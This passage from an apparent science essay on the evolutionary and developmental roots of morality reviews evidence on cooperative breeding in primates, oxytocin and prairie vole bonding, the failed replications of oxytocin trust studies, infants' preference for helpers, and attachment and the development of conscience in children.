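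In her hypothesis, shared care also shaped infants' minds. A baby ape has one carer, who never puts it down, but a baby with several possible carers has to work out who is willing to help and win them over by smiling, babbling or crying. Hrdy argues that the babies who were best at this got the most food and care, so selection favoured an interest in other people's feelings and intentions long before our ancestors had language or very large brains.

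Of these two pressures, only the one on helpers directly favours caring. A baby that charms its aunt into feeding it is looking after itself. But its attention to her reactions could be the beginning of the concern for approval, another part of Darwin's social instinct. Darwin derived that concern from sympathy, whereas on Hrdy's account it may have started as a way to get fed.

Hrdy favours shared child care over war between groups as the explanation for human cooperation. Archaeologists have found little evidence of warfare much before 12,000 years ago. Chimpanzees are also hostile to their neighbours, and she asks why selection did not make them just as cooperative as us.

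Burkart and her co-authors argued in 2025 that shared care must have come before large brains. Larger-brained primates grow up more slowly and have fewer young. They calculated that an ape raising its young without help could not reproduce fast enough to avoid extinction if its brain exceeded about 665 cubic centimetres, whereas women's brains average 1,213. Human mothers reproduce fast enough because they have the next baby long before the last child can feed itself, at intervals of a little over three years among nomadic foragers. The threshold is an estimate from living primates, but the argument gives Hrdy's hypothesis a definite order of events, which researchers can test using fossil teeth because teeth record the age of weaning.

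### Pulling a handle for someone else

If shared care makes animals generous, species that share more care should be more generous. Burkart, Allon and colleagues tested this in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014), using 24 groups from 15 primate species: two lemurs, seven monkeys from the Americas, two macaques, three apes and humans. The humans were three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich, whose teachers stayed out of the room.

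The researchers put a board outside the cage on sloping rails. An animal could pull the board to the wire with a handle, but the board slid away as soon as the animal let go. In training, the food lay close enough to the handle for one animal to pull with one hand and eat with the other. In the test, the food lay more than two arms' lengths away, so the animal holding the handle could only bring it within reach of another animal.

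Each group had five test sessions of 70 such trials, alternating with five sessions in which the bowl was empty, to check whether the animals simply liked pulling. If a group kept delivering food, the researchers then blocked access to the bowl with a fine grid. Animals that were pulling to feed their companions should gradually have stopped. Each group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which food reached another member. Deliveries counted only if they came from animals that pulled more often when the bowl held food than when it was empty.

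Lion tamarins, small South American monkeys that share child care, delivered food in 98.6 per cent of trials in their last regular session, while lion-tailed macaques delivered none in their last two.

Burkart and colleagues then compared how well various traits predicted the scores, allowing for the tendency of related species to resemble each other. The best predictor was how much care infants got from anyone other than their mothers. On the standard measure of fit they used, a model that trails another by more than 10 points usually has almost no support. Without the human data, pair bonding came 16 points behind shared care, tolerance at food 18, brain size 20 and cooperative hunting 24. Larger-brained species tended to give less. The children's score lay close to the line the researchers had fitted to the other 14 species.

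### How much the test can support

Eleven of the 15 species were represented by a single group, which is a serious weakness because groups of the same species can differ a lot. The Japanese macaques scored zero in 2014. Bhattacharjee, Cousin and colleagues (2023), in *Prosociality in a despotic society*, ran a version of the same test with a much larger group that roamed a forested enclosure in Austria. Of the 25 macaques that took part, nine counted as prosocial, and they delivered food in 69 per cent of trials. Japanese macaques have steep hierarchies and do not breed cooperatively, so Burkart and colleagues would not predict this result. The criterion for counting as prosocial was fairly lenient, since only three of the nine pressed the handle significantly more often than in both control conditions. The macaques also gave far more to relatives than to others.

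Other results are mixed. In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm*, Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) gave the group test to thirteen bonobos, and the adults showed no prosociality. That fits the cooperative-breeding hypothesis and is harder to reconcile with the idea that bonobos became generous by domesticating themselves, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that young bonobos have shown more prosociality than adults. Some evidence counts against the cooperative-breeding hypothesis, however. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (2020) lists two cooperative breeders, cotton-top tamarins and meerkats, among the species that have failed tests of prosociality. Even among marmosets, Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*,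 found that groups with more female helpers were less generous.

A correlation across species also does not establish the cause, and this one depends heavily on one family of monkeys. Among primates, only humans and the marmoset and tamarin family are full cooperative breeders, so the trait has arisen only twice in the sample. The measure of care also included care by fathers. Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, object that devoted fathers are common in species where only the parents provide care, and that helpers may need no motive beyond those parents already have.

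Shared care might also be only one of the ways animals depend on each other. *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies* (Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which two macaques had to pull the two ends of a string at the same time. Across the six species tested, pairs succeeded more often in stricter hierarchies, but animals there worked with fewer partners. In the strictest societies 32 per cent of possible pairs ever cooperated, against 89 per cent in the most relaxed. The researchers conclude that animals help those they depend on, whether as allies, relatives or fellow carers. Tomasello has a similar idea, that I care about a partner's welfare if I will need that partner tomorrow. Hrdy's history would then be one case of a broader rule, which could also explain why some cooperation is open to the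 whole group and some only to a few friends.

### From feeding babies to dealing with adults

Marmosets share child care and have nothing like a moral code. Thornton and colleagues note that nobody has reported socially learned conventions in the marmoset family, although capuchins, which do not breed cooperatively, have some. Animals that share care can also be very cruel. Hrdy herself mentions that dominant female marmosets and meerkats sometimes kill their daughters' young.

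The defenders point to *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution*, in which Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik proposed that the generous motives of cooperative breeders had much larger effects in our lineage because our ancestors already had the minds of apes. Marmosets have these motives but not the intelligence of apes, while chimpanzees lack the motives. This is a reasonable answer, but because humans are the only primates with both, comparing living primates cannot show whether the combination produces norms.

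Thornton and colleagues also doubt that the pulling test measures anything marmosets do in the wild. Wild adults give food almost entirely to their own offspring or younger siblings, mostly by letting a begging youngster take it. When food passes between adults, the dominant female has usually stolen it. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* (2020) replies that adults often give food actively, by holding it out, calling the young and waiting for them to come. This answers the objection that the giving is mostly passive, but the recipients are still young.

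Feeding a baby is different from treating an adult fairly. Nobody blames a baby for taking more than its share or expects it to return a favour. Fairness among adults means noticing who has taken too much, sometimes refusing them, and accepting the same limits oneself. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, trace human cooperation to adults who had to find food together and to selection against cheats.

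Burkart and her co-authors have two replies. In 2014 they pointed out that unrelated animals who join a group of cooperative breeders often help as much as the relatives do, and that human bands contain several couples with obligations to their in-laws. Generosity could therefore have spread to everyone in the band. In 2025 they added that cooperation between adults draws on the same hormonal system as infant care, in which oxytocin is important. Both replies help to explain why people are generous to adults outside the family, but generosity to everyone would also benefit cheats. The pulling test cannot settle the matter, because the children in Zurich were giving away food they could not have reached themselves, whereas a four-year-old who hands back a toy gives up something the child could have kept.

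## Attachment, oxytocin and the brain circuits of care

Burkart and her co-authors assume that adults cooperate through the same hormonal system that makes them look after babies. Churchland's hypothesis depends on a similar assumption. She thinks the circuits that first bound mammalian mothers to their young now also bind people to mates, relatives and friends. She told Undark that many neurochemicals influence social behaviour, but that oxytocin is "essential for attachment", and that attachment then leads to "learning local norms and customs".

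To test whether oxytocin is essential for bonding, one group of biologists bred voles that could not respond to it, and the voles still bonded.

### From birth to friendship

Neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, produce oxytocin. It acts on cells that carry its receptor, a protein it binds to. Oxytocin makes the womb contract during birth and makes milk flow when a newborn suckles. Biologists knew of these two effects before they found that it also helps to start maternal behaviour in rodents (Berendzen and Manoli, 2022, *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*). For instance, virgin female mice will fetch stray pups back to the nest, as nursing mothers do, if researchers stimulate their oxytocin neurons.

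To look after a pup for weeks, a mother has to want to be near it. The proposed explanation centres on the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain that helps animals learn what is worth seeking. Two signalling molecules reach it, oxytocin from the hypothalamus and dopamine from the midbrain. If both arrive while the animal is close to one individual, that individual's smell and touch become rewarding. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* (Nuccio, Grippo and Singh, 2026) describes how dopamine in the accumbens of prairie voles helps a bond to form when it binds to one type of receptor (D2) but prevents bonding when it binds to another (D1). The brain's own opioids, which resemble morphine, also help females to bond.

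Vasopressin differs from oxytocin in only two of its nine amino acids, and each molecule can bind to the other's receptors. Vasopressin seems to matter more in males.

Attachment also shows in distress at separation. Nuccio and his co-authors report that prairie voles kept alone for four to eight weeks show more signs of anxiety and depression than voles housed with a sibling. The isolated voles' hearts also beat faster, and they react to harmless surroundings as if to a threat. Churchland thinks the pain of separation, exclusion and disapproval grew out of an older system, and Pazhoohi's (2018) review of *Braintrust* quotes her as saying that it "exploits, expands, and modifies what is already in place for physical pain". This part of the hypothesis matters for norms because children can learn from disapproval only if they mind it.

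None of this yet explains bonds between adults. Mates form lasting pairs in only about 4 to 9 per cent of mammal species, a pattern called social monogamy. Much of what biologists know about the chemistry of these bonds comes from the prairie vole.

### Voles that prefer their partners

Prairie voles are small rodents from central North America. Biologists trapping them kept catching the same male and female together, whereas they caught the closely related meadow voles alone. Prairie vole fathers help raise the pups, and grown offspring often stay in the nest and help with the next litter.

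Researchers use the partner preference test to measure a vole's bond with its partner. They tether the partner at one end of a box and a stranger of the same sex as the partner at the other, then let the vole wander between them, typically for three hours. A bonded prairie vole does most of its huddling with its partner. Meadow voles, according to *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives*, spend little time with either animal.

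Prairie voles form pairs and montane voles don't, and the two species also differ in where their oxytocin receptors lie. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles have more receptors in reward-related regions, including the accumbens, while montane voles have more in regions that control sexual behaviour. The same molecule could therefore make a mate rewarding in one species and not in the other. Because the two species can differ in many other ways, researchers used drugs to test whether the receptors cause the bonding.

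Infusing oxytocin into a female prairie vole's brain makes her prefer the male she is with over a stranger, and a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevents this. In males, blocking the vasopressin receptor V1a before mating can prevent both the preference for the partner and the usual attacks on strangers. Other teams used viruses to change the number of oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens. Females with extra receptors formed preferences more readily, and females with fewer became worse at bonding and caring for pups. By about 2015, the case that pair bonding depends on oxytocin and vasopressin looked very strong.

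Oxytocin also affects how prairie voles treat stressed companions. *A narrative review on oxytocin at the intersection of sleep, stress* describes experiments in which voles groomed these companions and came to match their anxiety, a response that depended on oxytocin. Such grooming is closer to caring than huddling is, although it may also calm the groomer.

Whether more oxytocin signalling increases attachment may depend on its timing. Johnson, Zweig and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding*, injected male prairie voles with a drug that selectively activates oxytocin receptors. In one experiment, males that received the drug before spending four hours with a female bonded more readily. In a second, males that received it after the four hours, just before the test, showed no significant preference for her, though males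 injected with an inactive solution did. The researchers suggest that active receptors signal that a partner is already present, so the male has less reason to seek her out. This explanation is tentative because the second experiment had only eight or nine males in each group.

### Bonding without the receptor

In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues used gene editing to breed voles with no working oxytocin receptors. They made three lines, each with a different mutation in the receptor gene, so that an accidental change elsewhere in one line's DNA could not account for the result. A labelled molecule that normally binds to the receptor did not bind in any of the three lines.

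Each vole then lived for a week with an ordinary vole of the opposite sex. In the preference test, males and females of all three lines huddled with their partners much more than with strangers, about as much as ordinary voles did. Most also attacked strangers more than partners, though the males of one line did not.

The mutants were also attentive parents, spending as much time with their pups as ordinary voles did, but they had more trouble nursing them. When mouse mothers lack the receptor, all their pups die within a day because the milk does not flow. Many of the mutant voles' pups survived, but the mothers raised fewer per litter than ordinary voles did, and the pups weighed less at weaning.

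Drugs that block the receptor may have prevented bonding because they also blocked something else, such as vasopressin receptors. Berendzen and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the virus experiments impaired bonding without using blocking drugs.

Another possibility is that the brain compensates during development. A vole that lacks the receptor from conception has its whole early life to adjust, unlike an adult given a drug. Zebrafish show a similar kind of compensation. They develop severe defects if researchers reduce the activity of a certain blood-vessel gene, but fish with no working copy of the gene look normal because other genes become more active. Sue Carter, who did much of the early work on prairie voles, told Wyoming Public Media (2023) that vasopressin might stand in for oxytocin.

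Studies have found no obvious compensation of this kind. Berendzen and colleagues saw no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin production, and a later team found that accumbens slices from the mutants released less oxytocin, from fewer sites. Subtler adjustments remain possible. Zoe Donaldson, a neuroscientist who studies vole bonds and took no part in that work, said in The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* that findings from animals altered in this way should be "taken with a pinch of salt", since nobody knows how much their brains compensated while developing.

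Ordinary voles may also already have a second route to bonding. Oxytocin can act through the V1a receptor, so voles without the oxytocin receptor might still have enough signalling to form a bond. This explanation does not require any adjustment during development, but it is hard to reconcile with the older results. If adult voles already have a second route, a drug that blocks only the oxytocin receptor should not stop them bonding. The explanation is therefore most plausible if the drugs also acted on other receptors, and even then it would not explain the virus experiments.

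Two experiments would help to decide. Berendzen and colleagues propose breeding voles that lack the V1a receptor, and voles that lack both V1a and the oxytocin receptor. The other experiment is to switch off the oxytocin receptor gene in adults, so that the animals cannot compensate for its loss during development. Loth, Mesch and colleagues (2025), in *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain*, built a tool for this that cut the gene's activity in the nucleus accumbens by 87 per cent. They measured only gene activity, not whether the animals could still bond.

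### Slower bonds and lost friends

In studies from 2024, the mutant voles took about twice as long as ordinary voles to bond with a mate. This could reconcile the drug experiments with the genetic ones, because a vole that bonds slowly would seem unable to bond if it were tested after only a short time with its mate.

The newest study complicates this. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in the accumbens while voles met, mated and chose between partner and stranger. Females without the receptor were less sociable than ordinary females when they first met a male, but after six hours, about as long as ordinary females need to form a preference, they preferred him just as clearly. The receptor's absence made more difference in males. After five days with a female, all ten ordinary males preferred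 her to a stranger, but of the nine males without the receptor, five strongly preferred their partner and three strongly preferred the stranger.

In the mutant males that stayed with their partners, the accumbens responded more strongly to the partner than to a stranger, as it did in ordinary males. So a partner can gain a special effect on the reward system without the oxytocin receptor. Long and colleagues think that oxytocin makes this outcome more reliable by helping females to accept a mate and males to stay with one, but the evidence is limited because only three voles were unfaithful.

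Lacking oxytocin receptors seems to impair friendship more. *Affiliation, Aggression, and Selectivity of Peer Relationships in Meadow and Prairie Voles* notes that prairie voles also form lasting preferences for companions of the same sex, which rats and mice apparently don't under ordinary conditions. Annaliese Beery, Alexis Black and their colleagues studied such pairs in *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships* (2025). Ordinary voles develop a preference for a new companion after about a day together. Sanders, writing for the University of California, reports that voles without the receptor showed no preference after a day and needed up to a week.

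The researchers then put the voles into a set of connected chambers with several others. Ordinary voles at first stayed near the animals they knew and mixed later, but the mutants mixed at once, "as if they didn't even have a partner in there with them", as Beery put it. In a third test, voles could press a lever to reach another animal. Ordinary females usually worked harder to reach a mate or a friend than to reach a stranger, while mutant females worked harder only for a mate.

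The mutants were also less aggressive towards strangers and less inclined to avoid them. Beery concludes that oxytocin has less to do with how social voles are than with "who they are social with". Voles with normal oxytocin signalling are more loyal to their companions and less welcoming to other voles, so the hormone's role is more selective than its popular name, the love hormone, suggests.

### A nasal spray for trust

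Much of oxytocin's fame in moral psychology comes from one experiment. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) gave male students in Zurich a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo and had them play an investment game. The investor had 12 monetary units and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 to an anonymous trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. An investor who sent everything could earn the most, but he would be left with nothing if the trustee returned nothing.

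Of the 29 investors who inhaled oxytocin, 13 sent all their money to the trustee, compared with 6 of the 29 who inhaled a placebo. Oxytocin didn't make trustees return more. It also made no difference to how much investors sent in another version of the game, where chance rather than a person determined how much came back. Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that oxytocin makes people more willing to trust others, not just to gamble.

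The result fitted the vole work of the time so well that dozens of studies followed. Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015) reviewed them in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* and found that the effect had not replicated well. Across the pooled replication attempts, the average effect was not reliably different from zero. Other studies had measured oxytocin in blood, but the usual methods were unreliable. Large samples showed no consistent links between trust and variants of the oxytocin receptor gene.

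One remaining defence of the 2005 result was that later experiments had changed the procedure, in particular by leaving out the brief contact players had with one another before the game. In *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, Declerck and colleagues (2020) restored that contact for only some players. They published their plan before collecting data and tested 677 men, with a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. Oxytocin had no effect on trust among the men who had had contact. A later search through the data hinted that it might increase trust among distrustful men who had not had contact, but the team said this needed confirming. Ernst Fehr was an author of both the original study and the replication, so it is hard to blame the failure on hostile or careless experimenters.

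It would therefore not be safe to treat the 2005 finding as evidence for Churchland's hypothesis.

Researchers still cite the finding, although the evidence no longer supports it. Johnson and colleagues (2024) list greater trust among the effects of oxytocin sprays in people, but they also note that oxytocin enters the brain poorly, which is a reason to doubt the effect.

A different line of research fits Beery's findings in voles better. In *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (2010), De Dreu and colleagues put men into small groups that competed for money. Men who had inhaled oxytocin gave more to a pool that helped their own group but did not spend more on harming the other group. In *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), De Dreu and colleagues gave Dutch men dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several. Men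 given oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name than someone with an Arab or German one, a difference that did not appear in men given a placebo.

Beery sees a parallel between these findings and her own. But the human experiments were small, included only men and used the same kind of spray as the trust studies, so they deserve similar caution until someone repeats them on the scale of the 2020 replication.

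### Attachment without an essential molecule

Churchland's statement that oxytocin is "essential for attachment" is false of prairie voles if it means that they need the oxytocin receptor to bond, since mutant voles without it still do. Her broader claim in *Braintrust*, as Pazhoohi paraphrases it, is that morality depends on the network of oxytocin and vasopressin together. The mutant voles do not refute this claim, because vasopressin and its receptors still work in them. Voles with working receptors for neither hormone would test it much better.

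Her central idea, that people learn norms because they are attached to others, doesn't require any particular molecule. Similarly, hunger would still explain why animals look for food if it depended on five hormones instead of one. Berendzen and Manoli even suggest that bonding survives the loss of the receptor because selection has strongly favoured development that reliably produces bonding. If so, attachment matters more to voles than any single signal that produces it.

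The new evidence weakens the argument that all these bonds are extensions of a mother's bond with her young, which rested mainly on the fact that oxytocin seemed to serve them all. Voles without the oxytocin receptor will work for access to a mate but not to a friend, so the two bonds must depend on different things. Beery also suspects that friendship came before monogamy in voles, because most of the species she has tested so far form friendships and only a couple are monogamous. Friendship could still have grown out of maternal care, but the shared use of oxytocin is no longer enough to show that it did.

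Unlike most norms, attachment is also selective. A prairie vole that grooms its distressed partner may attack a stranger. The rule against snatching toys protects every child in the nursery, including those a four-year-old doesn't like. A bond with a parent could give the child a reason to care when the parent disapproves of snatching, but the child would still have to learn that the rule covers children with whom it has no bond.

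## Early attachment and the first moral responses of children

Children may care how strangers treat one another before anyone teaches them that the rule about toys applies to everybody. Psychologists have looked for this concern in babies too young to have learned much about right and wrong, and for a time they seemed to have found it.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies of 6 and 10 months a puppet show. A wooden shape with eyes, the Climber, tried and failed to get up a steep hill. A second shape, the Helper, sometimes bumped it up to the top, and a third, the Hinderer, sometimes bumped it back down. When the babies had seen enough to lose interest, an experimenter held out the Helper and the Hinderer to see which one they would reach for. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the Helper. They showed no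 such preference when a lifeless object took the Climber's place. They also chose the Helper over a neutral shape, and a neutral shape over the Hinderer. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that the ability to judge individuals by how they treat others is innate.

In 2012, *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offered a simpler explanation. The Climber bounced when it reached the top, and babies may like whatever appears alongside bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this by comparing the effect of the bounce with that of a social cue, the direction of the Climber's gaze. The babies preferred the Helper only when the Climber looked towards the top of the hill, which suggests they had to see what it was trying to do.

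Other laboratories had trouble replicating the result. In a related study, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another to open a box, but Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues failed twice to repeat this in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (2015). Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone used the hill scenario again in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the Helper.

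The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment. For *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories and analysed results from 567. Of those who saw the Climber, 49.34 per cent chose the Helper. Of those who saw characters push a lifeless object, 55.85 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed from chance. Lucca and colleagues, who included Hamlin, concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies had estimated, develops later, or does not exist.

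Defenders of the original idea reply that the hill test is only one of many. *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited* pooled 181 published and unpublished results from 4,036 children aged up to 32 months, and estimated that 64 per cent preferred the kinder character. But larger studies found smaller effects, which often means that small studies are published mainly when they find an effect. The new analysis detected no such bias, although Margoni and Surian had found signs of it in an earlier analysis, *Infants’ Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*.

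A scene with a lost ball may work better than the hill scene. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed babies films over Zoom in which one puppet returned the ball and another took it away. The babies looked longer at the puppet that returned it. In two further experiments, one puppet behaved the same way throughout while the other broke its pattern in one of five scenes, and the babies no longer reliably favoured the more helpful one. Since real people are inconsistent, this would limit how useful the preference could be at home.

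In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian, Hamlin and colleagues showed five-day-old babies at a hospital in Catania two looping cartoons side by side. In one, a grey ball failed to climb a slope and another ball pushed it up; in the other, the second ball pushed it down. Fourteen of 18 newborns looked longer at the helping, for an average of 45.6 seconds against 30.1. In a control where the pushed ball never moved by itself, newborns showed no reliable preference. When the helping test was repeated with 18 new babies, 14 again looked longer at the helping, but the repeat did not include the control. Geraci and colleagues leave open whether the response has anything to do with morality, because newborns may just like to watch agents that move in line with each other.

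It is hard to see why five-day-olds could do something that hundreds of older babies could not. On the It's Innate podcast episode *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), Hamlin discussed the conflict and said she had recently struggled to repeat classic findings in the laboratory, though not online. Babies still seem likely to have a modest preference for helpers in some displays, but the near-unanimous choices of 2007 are not a safe basis for saying that they are born with a moral sense.

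Even a reliable preference for helpers might have another explanation. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) explores the possibility that babies take help as a sign that the helper cares about the particular individual being helped. This would fit Hrdy's hypothesis that babies had to work out which adults would look after them, but a baby could do this without favouring kind people in general.

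### Toddlers who help

The evidence that toddlers help is much stronger. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months with an adult who had small difficulties, such as straining to reach a clothes peg he had dropped or walking into a closed cabinet with his arms full. He never asked for help, and he didn't reward or thank the children. Twenty-two of the 24 helped at least once, usually within ten seconds. They seldom fetched a peg that he had thrown down on purpose, so a liking for fetching doesn't explain their help.

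*Why help others?* describes a test in which children aged two and a half could pull a lever that rewarded only themselves or one that rewarded a playmate too. Most chose to reward both, regardless of how the playmate had treated them before, so they were evidently not playing tit-for-tat.

Neither task requires the child to give up much. Margarita Svetlova and colleagues found in 2010 that toddlers had far more trouble helping when they had to give up something of their own. Handing back a snatched toy is harder for the same reason, since the child has to give up the toy.

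Toddlers could still have learned the easy kind of helping from their parents. In 2013, Warneken and Tomasello examined this with two-year-olds whose parents either left the room, sat silently, pointed out the problem, encouraged them to help or ordered them to help. The children helped about equally often in every case. Warneken and Tomasello had found in an earlier experiment that toddlers who received a toy for helping later helped less than those who had received praise or nothing.

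Younger children responded differently. Audun Dahl and colleagues (2017) encouraged and praised half of a group of 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months. Among infants under 15 months, those who were encouraged helped twice as often as the others and continued to help more after the encouragement stopped. Encouragement had no effect on the older infants. Children may therefore help without prompting by 18 months partly because adults have spent months thanking them for handing over objects. Toddlers seem to be interested in other people's tasks, and encouragement can build on that interest, but the experiments don't show that helping would appear without any encouragement.

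### Attachment and how to measure it

John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, proposed that babies inherit a system for staying close to a carer because babies that strayed were easy prey. Fright, tiredness or separation makes a child cry and cling until contact with the carer calms it. The child can then go off to explore, using the carer as a "secure base", in Bowlby's term. Over many such episodes it learns whether the carer will come when needed, and Bowlby thought it carried these expectations into its relationships with other people. A child used to being comforted might therefore find it natural to comfort someone else.

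John Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth devised the standard test, the Strange Situation, for children of about 12 to 18 months. It has eight short episodes in an unfamiliar playroom. A stranger joins the mother and child, and the mother leaves and comes back. Later she leaves again, and this time the child is alone at first. Observers pay most attention to the two reunions. A secure child greets its mother or goes to her for comfort, calms down and returns to its toys. An avoidant child ignores or turns away from her, while a resistant one clings angrily and won't settle. Later researchers added a disorganised group for children who show no clear strategy and may, for example, approach the mother and then freeze. In 2023 Sheri Madigan and colleagues combined results from more than 20,000 of these tests and found that about 52 per cent of children were secure.

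The test measures a relationship, so the same child can be secure with one parent and insecure with the other. It doesn't measure how much a child loves its mother. Nearly all children raised in families form attachments, though some of these attachments are insecure.

### How much security predicts

If Churchland is right that attachment leads to caring, secure children should on average be more considerate, and they are, by a small margin. Ashley Groh and colleagues (2014) combined 80 samples, totalling 4,441 children, and found that secure children scored 0.39 of a standard deviation higher than insecure children on how well they got on with peers. About 65 per cent of secure children do better than the average insecure child, compared with the 50 per cent expected if there were no difference. Getting on with peers includes popularity as well as kindness, so it is an imperfect measure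 of prosocial behaviour.

Studies of moral feelings find similarly weak associations. In one study reported in *Attachment and the Development of Moral Emotions in Children and Adolescents*, security correlated with empathy at 0.17 and with guilt at 0.26. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation associated with security, roughly 3 per cent for empathy and 7 per cent for guilt. Another study in the same review found that children with different attachment styles differed in shame but not in guilt.

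There is also less research on this idea than its popularity suggests. Costa Martins, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Attachment and the Development of Prosocial Behavior in Children and Adolescents*, found 703 articles on the subject, of which 16 met their criteria. Attachment and empathy could also influence each other. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents* that researchers think empathy improves attachment too, presumably because an empathic child is easier to be close to.

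According to the review of moral emotions, toddlers showed more concern for their mothers' distress and less for a stranger's as they grew from 16 to 22 months old. Less secure and more fearful children showed the stranger the least concern. Security may therefore help a child to sympathise with people outside the attachment bond, perhaps because a child who feels safe can attend to someone else's trouble. But a shy toddler may also feel sorry for a crying stranger and still be too frightened to go near.

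### Kochanska's studies of conscience

Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, followed children from infancy to school age to see how they come to obey rules when nobody is watching. In her laboratory, mothers asked toddlers to put toys away and told them not to touch some attractive toys on a low shelf. Some children treated the request as if it were their own idea and carried on without reminders, which Kochanska called committed compliance. Others showed what she called situational compliance, cooperating only while their mothers kept prompting them.

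Children who had willingly obeyed the ban on touching the toys were more likely to leave them alone once the mother had left the room, whereas grudging obedience predicted little. Children obeyed willingly more often when they and their mothers responded readily to each other and enjoyed each other's company. Kochanska argued that children in such relationships want to cooperate and so come to treat their parents' rules as their own.

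She also studied guilt by giving toddlers an object that an adult said was precious but that the researchers had rigged to fall apart. When it broke, some children looked away, squirmed or seemed distressed. An experimenter then brought back an intact copy and told them they had done nothing wrong. Children who had shown more guilt broke fewer rules when tested at four and a half, which supports Darwin's idea that feeling bad about past actions restrains later conduct.

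Which kind of parenting predicted conscience depended on the child's temperament. In fearful children, gentle discipline at two or three predicted a stronger conscience later. In fearless children, neither gentle nor harsh discipline made much difference, and a secure bond with the mother was the better predictor. Kochanska suggests that a fearful child is already uneasy after doing wrong, so a mild reprimand is enough and a harsh one only overwhelms it. On this account, a fearless child feels too little unease for reprimands to work and needs another reason to behave, such as wanting to please someone it loves.

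All these results are correlations in ordinary families, where a warm mother also gives her child half its genes. Inherited good nature could produce both the happy relationship and the child's conscience. An easygoing child is also easier to treat warmly. Studies that follow children over time show whether warmth or conscience was recorded first, but they can't rule out either explanation.

### Care and shared genes

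Twin studies can test whether genes explain attachment security. If they did, identical twins would be more alike in it than fraternal twins. Caroline Bokhorst and colleagues (2003) found no such difference in one-year-olds, and found that about half the variation in security came from the environment twins share. Genes matter more for empathy. In a study of 409 twin pairs, Ariel Knafo and colleagues (2008) found that the influence of genes on empathy grew between 14 and 36 months, while the influence of the shared home shrank.

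Studies of adopted children can help separate the effects of genes from those of parenting. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied 561 adoptive families and measured callous-unemotional behaviour, meaning little guilt, little concern for others and shallow emotion. Toddlers showed more of this behaviour if their biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour, even though the children had hardly met these women. They showed less if their adoptive mothers often praised and encouraged them, and when the adoptive mothers did this enough, the inherited risk no longer made a detectable difference.

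So the care a child receives predicts callousness even when parent and child share no genes. But a cold or difficult toddler may get less praise because of how it behaves, and studying adoptive families doesn't rule this out. Only randomly assigning babies to loving or unloving parents could, which researchers can't do.

### Names from a hat

The closest thing to such an experiment began in Bucharest in 2001, when many Romanian children still grew up in institutions and the city had almost no foster care. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to foster families they had trained and which would stay. They also followed 72 children who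 had always lived with their own families. Because the assignment was random, the two groups from the institutions should not differ systematically in genes or temperament.

Foster care made secure attachment much more common. Anna Smyke and colleagues (2010) classified 49 per cent of the foster children as secure at 42 months of age, compared with 18 per cent of those assigned to stay in an institution and 65 per cent of children who had never lived in one.

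The effect on callousness is less clear. In *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues asked the carers of the children, then aged 12, to complete a questionnaire about callous traits. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, but children assigned to stay in institutions were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off. Foster care may have prevented some severe cases without changing the average much, or the result may depend on the choice of cut-off. Carers' answers may also be biased, since carers usually know a child's history.

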